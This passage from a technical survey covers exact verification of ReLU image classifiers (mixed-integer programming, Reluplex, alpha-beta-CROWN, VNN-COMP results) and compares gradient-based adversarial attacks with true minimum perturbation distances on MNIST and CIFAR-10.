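Interval arithmetic is the bounding method that requires the least computation. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. In the first layer, this bound is exact under an L-infinity budget, because the pixels can vary independently. In later layers, the bound is usually too loose, because the inputs all depend on the same pixels.

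Suppose two units are always on and output x₁ + 1 and x₁ + 0.9, where x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A unit in the next layer subtracts the smaller output from the larger, so its z is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives z a lower bound of 1.3 − 1.6 = −0.3 and an upper bound of 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5. Because these bounds have opposite signs, the program would include a binary variable for this unit even though it is always on.

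Linear programming avoids this error. It maximises and minimises z subject to the constraints of all earlier layers, with the binary variables relaxed, and in the example it returns exactly 0.1. This takes up to two linear programs per unit. One could also keep the binary variables, which makes each bound an integer program. Contrary to what Cheng and colleagues had asserted, Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can stop such a program early and still use the bound it has proved, though in their own experiments they went no further than linear programming.

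Their procedure, progressive tightening, first bounds every unit with interval arithmetic, then uses linear programming only for units that could still be either on or off. It computes the upper bound first. If that is zero or less, the unit is always off and the lower bound isn't needed. Stopping early does not weaken the integer program, because a unit that is always on or always off needs no bounds.

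The same reasoning can rule out labels. If the highest score one class can reach within the budget is below the lowest score of some other class, the network can never predict the first class, so the program can leave it out.

### What each improvement contributes

To measure the effect of these ideas, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. The test network classifies MNIST digits and has 4,804 ReLUs, in two convolutional layers (where each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below) and one ordinary layer of 100 units. For each image, the solver had to decide whether any perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 leads to a wrong label. The times are means in seconds per image:

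| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Mean cases explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
| Bounds computed over the whole pixel range | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
| Same constant on both sides | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279 |

The full method spends nearly all its time computing bounds, and solving the integer program takes less than a tenth of a second. For more than 95% of the images, the solver finishes without branching.

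Bounds computed without the budget are the same for every image, so they need to be computed only once. This took 3,593 seconds, which the table does not include. The final program still contained the budget as a constraint, but the solver had to explore hundreds of cases per image, and 0.47% of the images reached the 1,200-second time limit.

With the same constant on both sides, most of the extra time went into computing bounds rather than the final search. This is probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the loosened constraints of all earlier layers, which leaves more units undecided and makes each program harder to solve.

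The test network was a favourable case, however. Its training had minimised an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, and this kind of training leaves few units undecided. Results for other MNIST networks at the same budget show how much this matters:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Undecided on average | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Upper bound on the loss | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 |
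| Small convolutional | PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional | Upper bound on the loss | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 |
| Two layers of 200 units | PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 3.69 |
| One layer of 500 units | Upper bound from a different relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312.43 |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The solver could not eliminate any labels for the 500-ReLU network, compared with an average of 6.6 for the small convolutional network in the first row. The numbers of undecided units and remaining labels predict running time better than network size does.

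Many weights in the 500-unit network were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set to zero the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's, then rescaled the rest. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that reached the time limit fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. The error on unperturbed images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. At least in this case, a network's owner can make exact checking easier with little loss of accuracy.

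Results also depend on the solver. On the small convolutional network in the first row, the commercial solver Gurobi settled every image in 3.52 seconds on average. The open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 18.92 and 35.78 seconds and left some images undecided.

### Exact adversarial error compared with PGD

The adversarial error of a network is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one image within the perturbation budget. This includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. An attack such as PGD gives a lower bound on this error, because it may miss perturbations that work.

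On the small convolutional network, PGD found an adversarial error of 4.11% at a budget of 0.1. The solver resolved all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processor cores, giving an exact error of 4.38%. The best upper bound proved by earlier methods was 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues describe the solver's result as the first exact adversarial accuracy for an MNIST classifier under an L-infinity budget.

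They also trained the same architecture for larger budgets and tested each network at the budget it was trained for. The last column below gives the share of correctly classified but vulnerable images for which PGD found no adversarial example.

| Budget | Error without perturbation | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
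| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD missed about one in nine of the images on which it could have succeeded, even though the two overall error rates are close. At 0.4, it missed more than two in five. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, in every network that Tjeng and colleagues tested.

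The exact errors apply to continuous pixels and are therefore upper bounds on the errors for quantised inputs.

In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion, in steps of 0.01, and computed PGD's success rate for each group. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the budget.

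A plausible explanation is that PGD succeeds only if following the gradient from its random starting point leads to a misclassified image. If the minimum distortion is far below the budget, misclassified images tend to fill more of the allowed region, so many starting points lead to them. If the minimum is just below the budget, they may occupy only a small pocket at the edge.

For images with the same minimum distortion, PGD did worse on the network trained for the larger budget, as long as the distortion was well below both networks' budgets. The budget alone therefore does not explain the misses. Training for a larger budget also seems to make the remaining adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient.

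This analysis used a weak version of PGD, with a single random start per image, and more starts would find some of the missed examples. The exact results therefore do not refute Mądry and colleagues, who concluded from runs with many starts that gradient-based attacks would find little more. But they do show that a low error under a quick PGD test can be misleading. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that one could exploit this by training a network so that as many minimum distortions as possible fall just below the budget, which would make the network look robust under PGD when it is not.

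CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, was harder. For a small convolutional network at a budget of 2/255, PGD found an adversarial error of 48.23%, and the solver proved that the true figure was between 49.84% and 50.20%. The largest network in the paper had 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any earlier exact checker had handled, although on average all but 1,906 of them were always on or always off for the perturbations allowed. At a budget of 8/255, the solver proved that this network's adversarial error was between 77.29% and 77.60%, while PGD found 76.52%. The solver reached the time limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of all images even without a perturbation.

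### Why the minimum distortion is harder to find

All the results so far use a fixed budget. A minimum-distortion program has no initial budget, so its bounds have to hold for every image in the pixel range. Using such wide bounds can greatly increase the total time, which rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds in the test with bounds over the whole pixel range, even though the solver could still use the budget as a constraint.

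In 2019, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact minimum targeted perturbations for 100 MNIST images on small networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. Under L-infinity, their method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact checker that extends logic solvers to ReLU networks. The true minimums were also more than twice the best lower bounds from methods that use only relaxations. A relaxation might therefore prove a network safe only up to a budget of 0.05 when it is safe up to 0.1.

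In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues tested both forms of the problem under the L1 norm and proposed a tighter encoding of the ReLU. The triangle is the best possible relaxation if one knows only the bounds on z, but a tighter one is possible because z is a weighted sum of inputs that have their own bounds.

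For example, suppose a unit has z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1, so z ranges from −1 to 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z is 0, so the correct output is 0. The relaxed big-M constraints reduce to y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − s and y ≤ s, which allow y = 0.5 when s = 0.5. But the unit's output can never exceed either input, so we can add the constraints y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂. The second forces y = 0 at this point.

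The tightest possible encoding of a single unit uses all constraints of this kind, but their number doubles with each input. The alternative is to add a variable for every input, which makes each relaxation slower to solve. Tsay and colleagues divide the inputs into a few groups and add one variable per group. The encoding is equivalent to big-M with a single group and tightest with one group per input. They sort the inputs by weight and group those with similar weights, which worked better than random groups.

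For the fixed-budget tests, Tsay and colleagues used 100 MNIST images and asked for the perturbation that puts a given wrong class furthest ahead of the right one. For the minimum-distortion tests, they minimised the L1 norm over the whole pixel range. The table gives the number of problems solved within an hour each, on networks with two hidden layers:

| Units per layer | Problem | Solved with big-M | Solved with two groups |
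|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Budget of 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | Budget of 10 | 97 | 98 |
| 50 | Minimum distortion | 52 | 93 |
| 100 | Budget of 2.5 | 92 | 100 |
| 100 | Budget of 5 | 38 | 59 |
| 100 | Minimum distortion | 7 | 13 |

For the network with 50 units per layer, the mean minimum distortion was 6.51 among the problems that all encodings solved. This is between the two budgets, but big-M solved almost every fixed-budget problem and only 52 minimum-distortion ones. The comparison is not exact, because the unsolved problems may have had larger minimums. However, Tsay and colleagues gave all the minimum-distortion runs an advantage by tightening their bounds with linear programming, which they did not do for the fixed-budget runs in the table. The target class also differed. It was the second most likely class in the minimum-distortion runs and a random class in the fixed-budget runs.

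An L1 budget tightens the bounds from interval arithmetic less than an L-infinity budget does. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L1 budget of 1 or more allows any one pixel to cross its whole range. Interval arithmetic treats the pixels separately, so it returns the same bounds as it would with no budget. Linear programming can include the limit on the sum of the absolute changes. For a first-layer unit, the dual-norm rule for linear classifiers also gives a bound. Ignoring the pixel range, z can move by at most the budget times the largest absolute weight.

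A minimum-distortion program has no preset perturbation budget, but a gradient-based attack can supply one. If the attack finds an adversarial perturbation of norm 4, the minimum norm is at most 4, so one can compute all bounds within that distance without excluding the optimum. An attack that finds a smaller perturbation therefore gives a tighter integer program and a better first incumbent.

Tsay and colleagues also checked fixed L-infinity budgets, and one of their results shows how much training matters. Their larger MNIST network has almost the same architecture as the small convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues, but was trained in the ordinary way. At a budget of 0.1, they solved one problem within the hour with big-M and five with the grouped encodings. Tjeng and colleagues had settled all 10,000 test images at that budget, using a network trained for robustness.

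More groups do not always help. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 units and a budget of 0.01, two groups raised the number of solved problems from 40 to 72, but four groups reduced it to 35.

*FormuEvo*, from August 2026, revisited the L1 minimum-distortion program, using a language model to write alternative versions of it as code. The system runs these on small test problems, discards any that give a wrong optimum, and gives the model solver statistics such as relaxation quality and the number of cases explored. The model then combines or revises the fastest versions, over five generations.

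The final test used 100 problems on networks with 40 inputs, 160 hidden units and 20 classes, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. The standard program solved 71 and averaged 69.5 seconds (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow runs). The best evolved version solved 86 and averaged 21.4 seconds. An earlier language-model method, which only adds constraints to an existing program, solved 73.

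The evolved program differs from the standard one in two ways. It writes the change to each pixel as an increase minus a decrease, both non-negative, and minimises their sum over all pixels. It also gives each ReLU separate lower and upper bounds. Splitting the change does not tighten the relaxation, so any tightening must come from the bounds. Tjeng and colleagues had already used separate bounds in their encoding. *FormuEvo* took the problem from their paper, but its standard program uses the same constant on both sides. The language model therefore found a known improvement without being given it, and the threefold speed-up is relative to a weaker program than the one available in 2019.

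### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

The fastest exact checkers still use branch and bound, but they replace the linear program at each step with linear bound propagation, which takes less computation. They no longer give the whole problem to a general integer-programming solver.

This method encloses the graph of each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. It then works backwards through the layers, combining the lines into one linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the right class's lead over a given wrong class. For an L-infinity budget, the formula for linear classifiers gives this function's minimum. If the minimum is positive, no perturbation within the budget can produce that wrong class. Otherwise, the checker splits an undecided unit into an "on" case and an "off" case and computes new bounds for each. Most of the computation is matrix products, which a graphics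 processor can compute for many cases at once.

The best-known checker of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, and it adds cutting planes (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). For smaller networks it still uses an integer program, but it computes the bounds with its own propagation method instead of linear programming, which is slower.

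α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 and PyRAT third with 1,228.4. Each correct answer within the time limit earned 10 points, and each wrong one cost 150, before the organisers rescaled the scores so that every benchmark counted equally. On the main set of benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample.

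The benchmarks included these networks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |

The competition also included VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters. The questions about it ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The checkers could not necessarily settle every question about a network in the benchmarks.

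Training still affects what can be verified. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with bound propagation, which favours networks that are easy to verify. Images that a basic version of the method could settle were then removed to keep the benchmark difficult. The vision transformers had two or three layers, and their perturbation budget was one pixel level, 1/255.

Another 2025 benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests whether checkers give false proofs. Every question in it has a counterexample, so any claim of safety probably comes from a bug in the checker. Some of the counterexamples are designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find. Hidden counterexamples like those Tjeng and colleagues described in 2019 have thus become a standard test for exact checkers.

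The next VNN-COMP took place in Lisbon in July 2026. α,β-CROWN again came first, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Ten of the 13 entries, including the top eight, ran on the machine with a graphics processor. Much current work tries to reduce the number of cases that branch and bound has to explore. For example, Davis and colleagues (2026) made α,β-CROWN and another checker, Marabou, faster by adding lookahead, which evaluates possible splits before choosing one.

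The competition's robustness questions limit each pixel to an interval, as an L-infinity budget does, and require only a yes-or-no answer, so finding a minimum distortion with these checkers takes bisection on the budget. An L1 or L2 budget also limits the combined change across pixels, so intervals for individual pixels allow a much larger set of images than the budget does.

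## True minimum distances and gradient-based attacks on small networks

Tjeng and colleagues counted the images on which PGD failed at a fixed budget. A different experiment is needed to measure how much larger than necessary an attack's perturbations are. One runs a minimum-norm attack and an exact solver on the same image, then divides the attack's distance by the minimum distortion. A ratio of 1 means the attack found a smallest perturbation, and 1.1 means its perturbation is 10% too large. The solver has to finish, so these measurements exist only for small networks.

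### The Carlini-Wagner attack and a satisfiability-based solver

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They targeted all nine wrong labels for each of ten test images. In each of these 90 cases, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and then used Reluplex to look for a smaller perturbation.

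Reluplex is a logic-based checker that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, rather than solving an integer program. Given a network, an image and a distance, it either returns a misclassified input within that distance or proves that none exists. Carlini and colleagues used these answers to find the minimum distance by bisection, starting with the range from zero to the attack's distance and stopping when the range was narrower than 0.001.

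The minimum distortion depends on the network, the image, the norm and the set of valid inputs, but not on the solver. If one solver proves that no perturbation below 0.038 works, another cannot find one of 0.035 unless one of them has made an error. Two exact solvers may return different perturbations of the same norm, and the minimum distortions they report may differ by the tolerance, which is 0.001 here. The choice of solver affects the running time, and therefore which cases get an answer.

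The L1 norm was harder for Reluplex because the solver had to express each absolute change as a ReLU, using |d| = ReLU(2d) − d. This added 784 ReLUs to a network that had 72. Bisection also takes longer from a larger starting distance, with about 13 steps needed from an L1 distance of 7.5, compared with six from an L-infinity distance of 0.042.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests on a network with the same architecture after adversarial training, which trains a network on images that PGD has perturbed. The table covers the cases in which Reluplex finished:

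| Training | Norm | Cases solved, of 90 | Mean attack distance | Mean minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column is the average of each case's percentage improvement, so it differs from the improvement calculated from the two mean distances. Six cases are too few to conclude anything about L1 on the ordinary network. In the other three rows, the attack was close to optimal on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance.

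The solved cases are not a random sample. On the ordinary network under L-infinity, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 in the solved cases and 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex mostly finished where the perturbations were small. In the 52 unsolved cases, Reluplex had improved on the attack's distance by only about 2% on average when time ran out. The attack may have been nearly optimal there, or Reluplex may have needed more time to find much smaller perturbations.

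### Why gradient descent stops short

Carlini and colleagues traced the large gaps to local minima. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the closest adversarial example and towards a more distant one. When they started with a small step from the original image towards the true minimum, gradient descent converged to it. Starting with random steps did not help much.

The number of pixels probably explains the difference. In 784 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√784, or 1/28. A random step therefore moves the image towards or away from the true minimum, with equal probability, by only about 4% of the step's length. The finding explains the failures, but it does not provide a better attack, because taking the right step requires knowing where the minimum is.

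When the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for other labels on the same image. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, for example, the true L-infinity minimums were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's distances.

Because failures are correlated across target labels, trying all nine gives less protection against overestimating the untargeted minimum than it seems to. If failures were independent, an attack that missed the best perturbation for one label would often find a good one for another at a similar distance.

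### What the exact distances showed about adversarial training

Reluplex finished on both networks in 35 of the L-infinity cases. In these, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so the attack alone would have given nearly the same estimate of the increase. It could not have ruled out that the training had only made adversarial examples harder to find, but the exact distances do so for these 35 cases.

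The gain was uneven. In seven of the 35 cases, the minimum distortion was smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

Carlini and colleagues propose this as a general test for defences that lack a proof. The tester applies the defence to a network small enough for an exact solver and measures the true minimum distances. They argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where the solver can expose the failure. Success on the small network does not guarantee success on a large one, but it shows that the defence can do more than defeat current attacks.

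The adversarially trained network was also much easier to check, so more of its cases were solved. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this was because fewer of its ReLUs switch between on and off. But when they counted the units that changed state between each image and its adversarial example, they found no significant difference between the two networks.

### L2 attacks on 50 images

The Carlini-Wagner attack was originally an L2 attack, so tests under L1 and L-infinity may understate its strength. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, measured L2 distances. They reimplemented the integer program of Tjeng and colleagues and ran it on the first 50 MNIST test images with two small networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and the other with two layers of 50 and 15 units.

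They tested three established attacks. One was Carlini-Wagner. Another was the approximation from the 2013 paper that introduced the problem, which goes by the name of its optimisation method, L-BFGS. The last was DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The table gives the ratio of each attack's distance to the true minimum, with Croce and Hein's own attack in the last row:

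| Attack | One hidden layer: mean | Maximum | Two hidden layers: mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| Region sampling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

L-BFGS was the worst attack on one network and the best of the established attacks on the other, so an attack's success on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

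Croce and Hein plotted all 50 ratios for the best established attack on each network. The attack came close to the optimum on about 70% of the images, but was clearly worse on the rest and much worse on a few. The mean doesn't show this variation. For Carlini-Wagner on the first network, one image accounts for about a third of the total excess over the minimum.

Like exact search, Croce and Hein's own attack uses the fact that one convex quadratic program can find the smallest L2 perturbation within a region where no hidden unit changes state. An exact solver has to account for every region, but their attack samples only some of them. It starts from DeepFool's perturbation, picks random points near the best adversarial examples found so far, and solves the quadratic program for the region around each point. With their settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

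Region sampling found the true minimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about two seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second, while the integer program took more than 1,000 seconds. Random steps work better here than they did for Carlini and colleagues, probably because each one leads to an exact solution within a region instead of another descent along the gradient.

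Region sampling did not keep this perfect record on larger networks. Croce and Hein compared it with Carlini-Wagner on 18 networks with up to 10,240 hidden units, for which they had no exact minimums. Region sampling's perturbations were smaller on average for 16 of the networks, by 1.3% to 9.0%. But for one image on a ten-layer MNIST network, Carlini-Wagner found a perturbation only 27% as large as region sampling's, which was therefore at least 3.7 times the minimum. On the deeper networks Croce and Hein searched for only one target label, which may explain some of these failures.

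### A pool of attacks on thousands of images

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a much larger comparison under the L-infinity norm, with 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They used three small architectures per dataset, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They trained each architecture in three ways: normally, with PGD examples, and with PGD examples plus a penalty and pruning that make exact checking easier.

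They ran seven attacks on every image and kept the smallest perturbation. The pool included PGD, the fast gradient sign method, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and even plain random noise. They then computed the exact minimum with MIPVerify, the integer-programming tool of Tjeng and colleagues, and gave it the pool's distance as a starting bound. They tested the pool with a slow and a fast group of settings:

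| Result, averaged over networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over the minimum, slow settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Excess over the minimum, fast settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Images within 1/255 of the minimum, slow settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Images within 1/255 of the minimum, fast settings | 77.8% | 98.7% |

The extra computation made little difference, and on CIFAR-10 the fast settings did slightly better. The fast settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the slow attacks and the exact solver together used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

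Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line for each network to predict the true minimum distances from the attack distances. These lines explained more than 99% of the variance on average. A pool of only three attacks did nearly as well on MNIST, and Marro and Lombardi concluded that the choice of attacks matters more than their number.

These figures leave out the images for which MIPVerify did not prove an optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, but 44% for one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The pool may do worse on those images, since whatever makes an image hard for the solver could also make it hard for the attacks, but nobody has the exact distances needed to check this.

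### Attacking, defending and computational complexity

Marro and Lombardi proved that making a ReLU network robust is harder, in the worst case, than attacking it, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. This result led them to ask, in the same paper, how good attacks are.

Deciding whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". Here the proof is the perturbation, and checking it means running the network once. The problem is also as hard as any in NP, because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If a and b are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". A fast method for attacking every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. The same is true for quantised inputs such as 8-bit images.

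The defender asks whether there are weights such that every perturbation within the budget leaves the label unchanged. Checking a proposed set of weights is difficult because it requires proving that no adversarial example exists. Marro and Lombardi showed that the defender's problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, even for a single image. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in this class would remain hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly.

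Marro and Lombardi see this result as explaining why researchers keep breaking new defences, but it is only loosely connected to practice. A network whose weights are all zero gives every image the same label and is perfectly robust, so robustness alone is easy to achieve in an ordinary network. The hard cases are networks built for the proof, whose adjustable parameters represent variables in a logical formula. They acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case and leave the average case open.

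The asymmetry applies to defences that work through training. Marro and Lombardi also describe Counter-Attack, a defence that runs an exact attack on every incoming image and refuses to classify it if any image within distance ε of it gets a different label. Suppose someone changes an image x by at most ε to get a different label. The original x is within ε of the changed image and has a different label, so Counter-Attack refuses to classify the changed image.

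To get past the check, an attacker has to change the image by more than ε and reach a point that has the wrong label and no other label within ε. This problem again combines an existential and a universal quantifier, and it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The check requires an NP-hard computation for each image, and the system also refuses harmless images that lie near a boundary. If a gradient-based attack replaces the exact one, every refused image still has a differently labelled point within ε, but some adversarial images may get through. How many do depends on how close the attack comes to the true minimum distance.

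### Scoring attacks without the true minimum

For networks beyond the reach of exact solvers, AttackBench scores each attack against the best distances that any tested attack found. To compute the score, Cinà and colleagues compare two curves, each showing how the network's accuracy falls as the budget grows, one for the attack being scored and one for the best distances. The score is a ratio of areas, which simplifies to

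score = sum of max(0, R − d) ÷ sum of (R − b).

Both sums run over the correctly classified images. For each image, d is the attack's distance and b is the smallest distance found by any attack. R is the largest b of all the images.

A high score does not prove that an attack is close to the true minimum. For example, suppose we test attacks A and B on three images, and the true minimums, which we do not know, are half the distances A finds.

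| Image | True minimum | Attack A | Attack B | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

R is 10, so the lower sum is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10. Attack A scores 10/10, or 100%, and attack B scores (5 + 4 + 0)/10, or 90%. If someone adds an attack C that finds the true minimums, R falls to 5 and the lower sum becomes 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. A's score then drops to 1/5, or 20%, and B's drops to zero, although neither attack has changed.

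A low score, however, proves that an attack is far from optimal. The best distance found is never below the true minimum, so an attack whose distances are well above the best ones found is at least as far above the true minimum distances.

AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The top scores on CIFAR-10 were 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L-infinity. No attack reached 100%, so each one missed perturbations that another attack found.

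The scores also revealed faulty tools. APGD, a version of the PGD attack that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% under L1 on CIFAR-10 with its original code but about 26% in another software library. By default, the library restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

Different attacks succeed on different images, so it makes sense to combine them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of passes among several attacks. Their procedure repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the average score most per added pass. They tuned the combinations on 17 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the mean scores on the 13 test networks were 98.9% under L1 and 99.6% under both L2 and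 L-infinity.

The usual alternative is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that tests a single budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a series of budgets to compare it with their combination. The combination scored at least as well on all 13 networks under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. But at AutoAttack's standard L-infinity budget, AutoAttack found more adversarial examples on eight of the 13 networks.

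Scionis and colleagues state that their distances are upper bounds on the true minimums and that the reference curve depends on the pool of attacks. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the curve can be misleading for networks without useful gradients. A score of 99.6% therefore means that the combination found almost everything the whole pool could find.

They also suggest a way to save computation when comparing defences. If a new network's accuracy curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new network, because more passes can only lower its curve. This is correct about the new network, but the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it even further.

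### A pool that missed most of the adversarial examples

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found a real network on which a whole group of attacks was far off. It was a publicly available MNIST network, trained against L-infinity perturbations with PGD. They tested it with an L2 budget of 2.0 on 500 images, of which it classified 98.4% correctly without any perturbation. The remaining accuracy depended greatly on the attack:

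| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.8% |
| PGD, one start | 81.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps | 65.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 53.6% |
| Region sampling, improved version | 3.2% |

Without the last row, PGD with 10,000 starts would look like a strong attack and the network would look fairly robust. Running Carlini-Wagner for ten times as many steps barely improved it. Earlier researchers had reduced the same network's accuracy to 35% at a budget of 1.5 by combining the best results of 11 attacks. Region sampling alone reduced it to 25.8% at the same budget.

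The improved version solves the quadratic programs approximately on a graphics processor, which makes it about 1,000 times faster. It also searches from different starting points, which it finds by moving training images from other classes towards the test image until each one reaches the decision boundary. These starting points may be why it succeeds where the gradient near the original image points the wrong way.

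The weak attacks also gave the wrong robustness ranking for two networks. At an L2 budget of 2.5, Carlini-Wagner with 100,000 steps left the L-infinity-trained network with 53.8% accuracy and a network trained against L2 perturbations with 46.4%. Region sampling reduced these accuracies to 0.4% and 41.6%.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the established attacks did well. Across three networks and five budgets, accuracy under Carlini-Wagner with 100,000 steps was at most 1.8 percentage points above the lowest accuracy under any attack. Croce and colleagues note that these networks were less robust, so even weaker attacks may find nearly optimal perturbations.

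### Average robustness and the worst cases

Marro and Lombardi conclude that current attacks estimate the minimum distortion very reliably. Their evidence is good for averages over many images on small networks. They also point out that an attack can be useful without being exact. If its distances were always 10% too large, one could correct for that.

They tested such a correction by fitting, for each network, a line that 1% of the true minimums should fall below. On MNIST images they had not used for the fit, between 1.0% and 1.2% of the true minimums fell below the line. Fitting the line requires exact minimums for the same network, so the correction does not help with networks too large for the solver.

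A small excess also has a limited effect on the accuracy measured at a fixed budget. If an attack's distances are always 4% too large, it misses only the images whose minimum distance is between 96% and 100% of the budget.

The average is little help in judging whether a particular image is safe. On Croce and Hein's small networks, even the best established attack clearly overestimated the minimum distance for about three images in ten. The average also does not identify the weakest images, which an adversary who can choose what to perturb will look for. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a network that withstands a weak attack may still be easy to fool with a better one.

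For a new kind of training, even the average can be badly wrong, despite a good ratio in another setting. Carlini and colleagues tested the same kind of adversarial training as Croce, Rauber and Hein. On their small network, the Carlini-Wagner attack came within about 12% of the true minimum under L-infinity and 6% under L1. On the larger network, under L2, the same attack missed most of the adversarial examples. An exact check on a small network can reveal that a defence causes attacks to miss adversarial examples, but if it finds no problem, that result holds only for the network and norm tested.

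## Digital images: what rounding does to a minimal perturbation

The attack distances in the previous section are for continuous pixel values. An attacker usually has to save the perturbed image as a file before sending it to a real classifier, and common formats such as PNG store each pixel value as a whole number. Rounding the pixel values can restore the original label, as it did under L-infinity in the three-pixel example.

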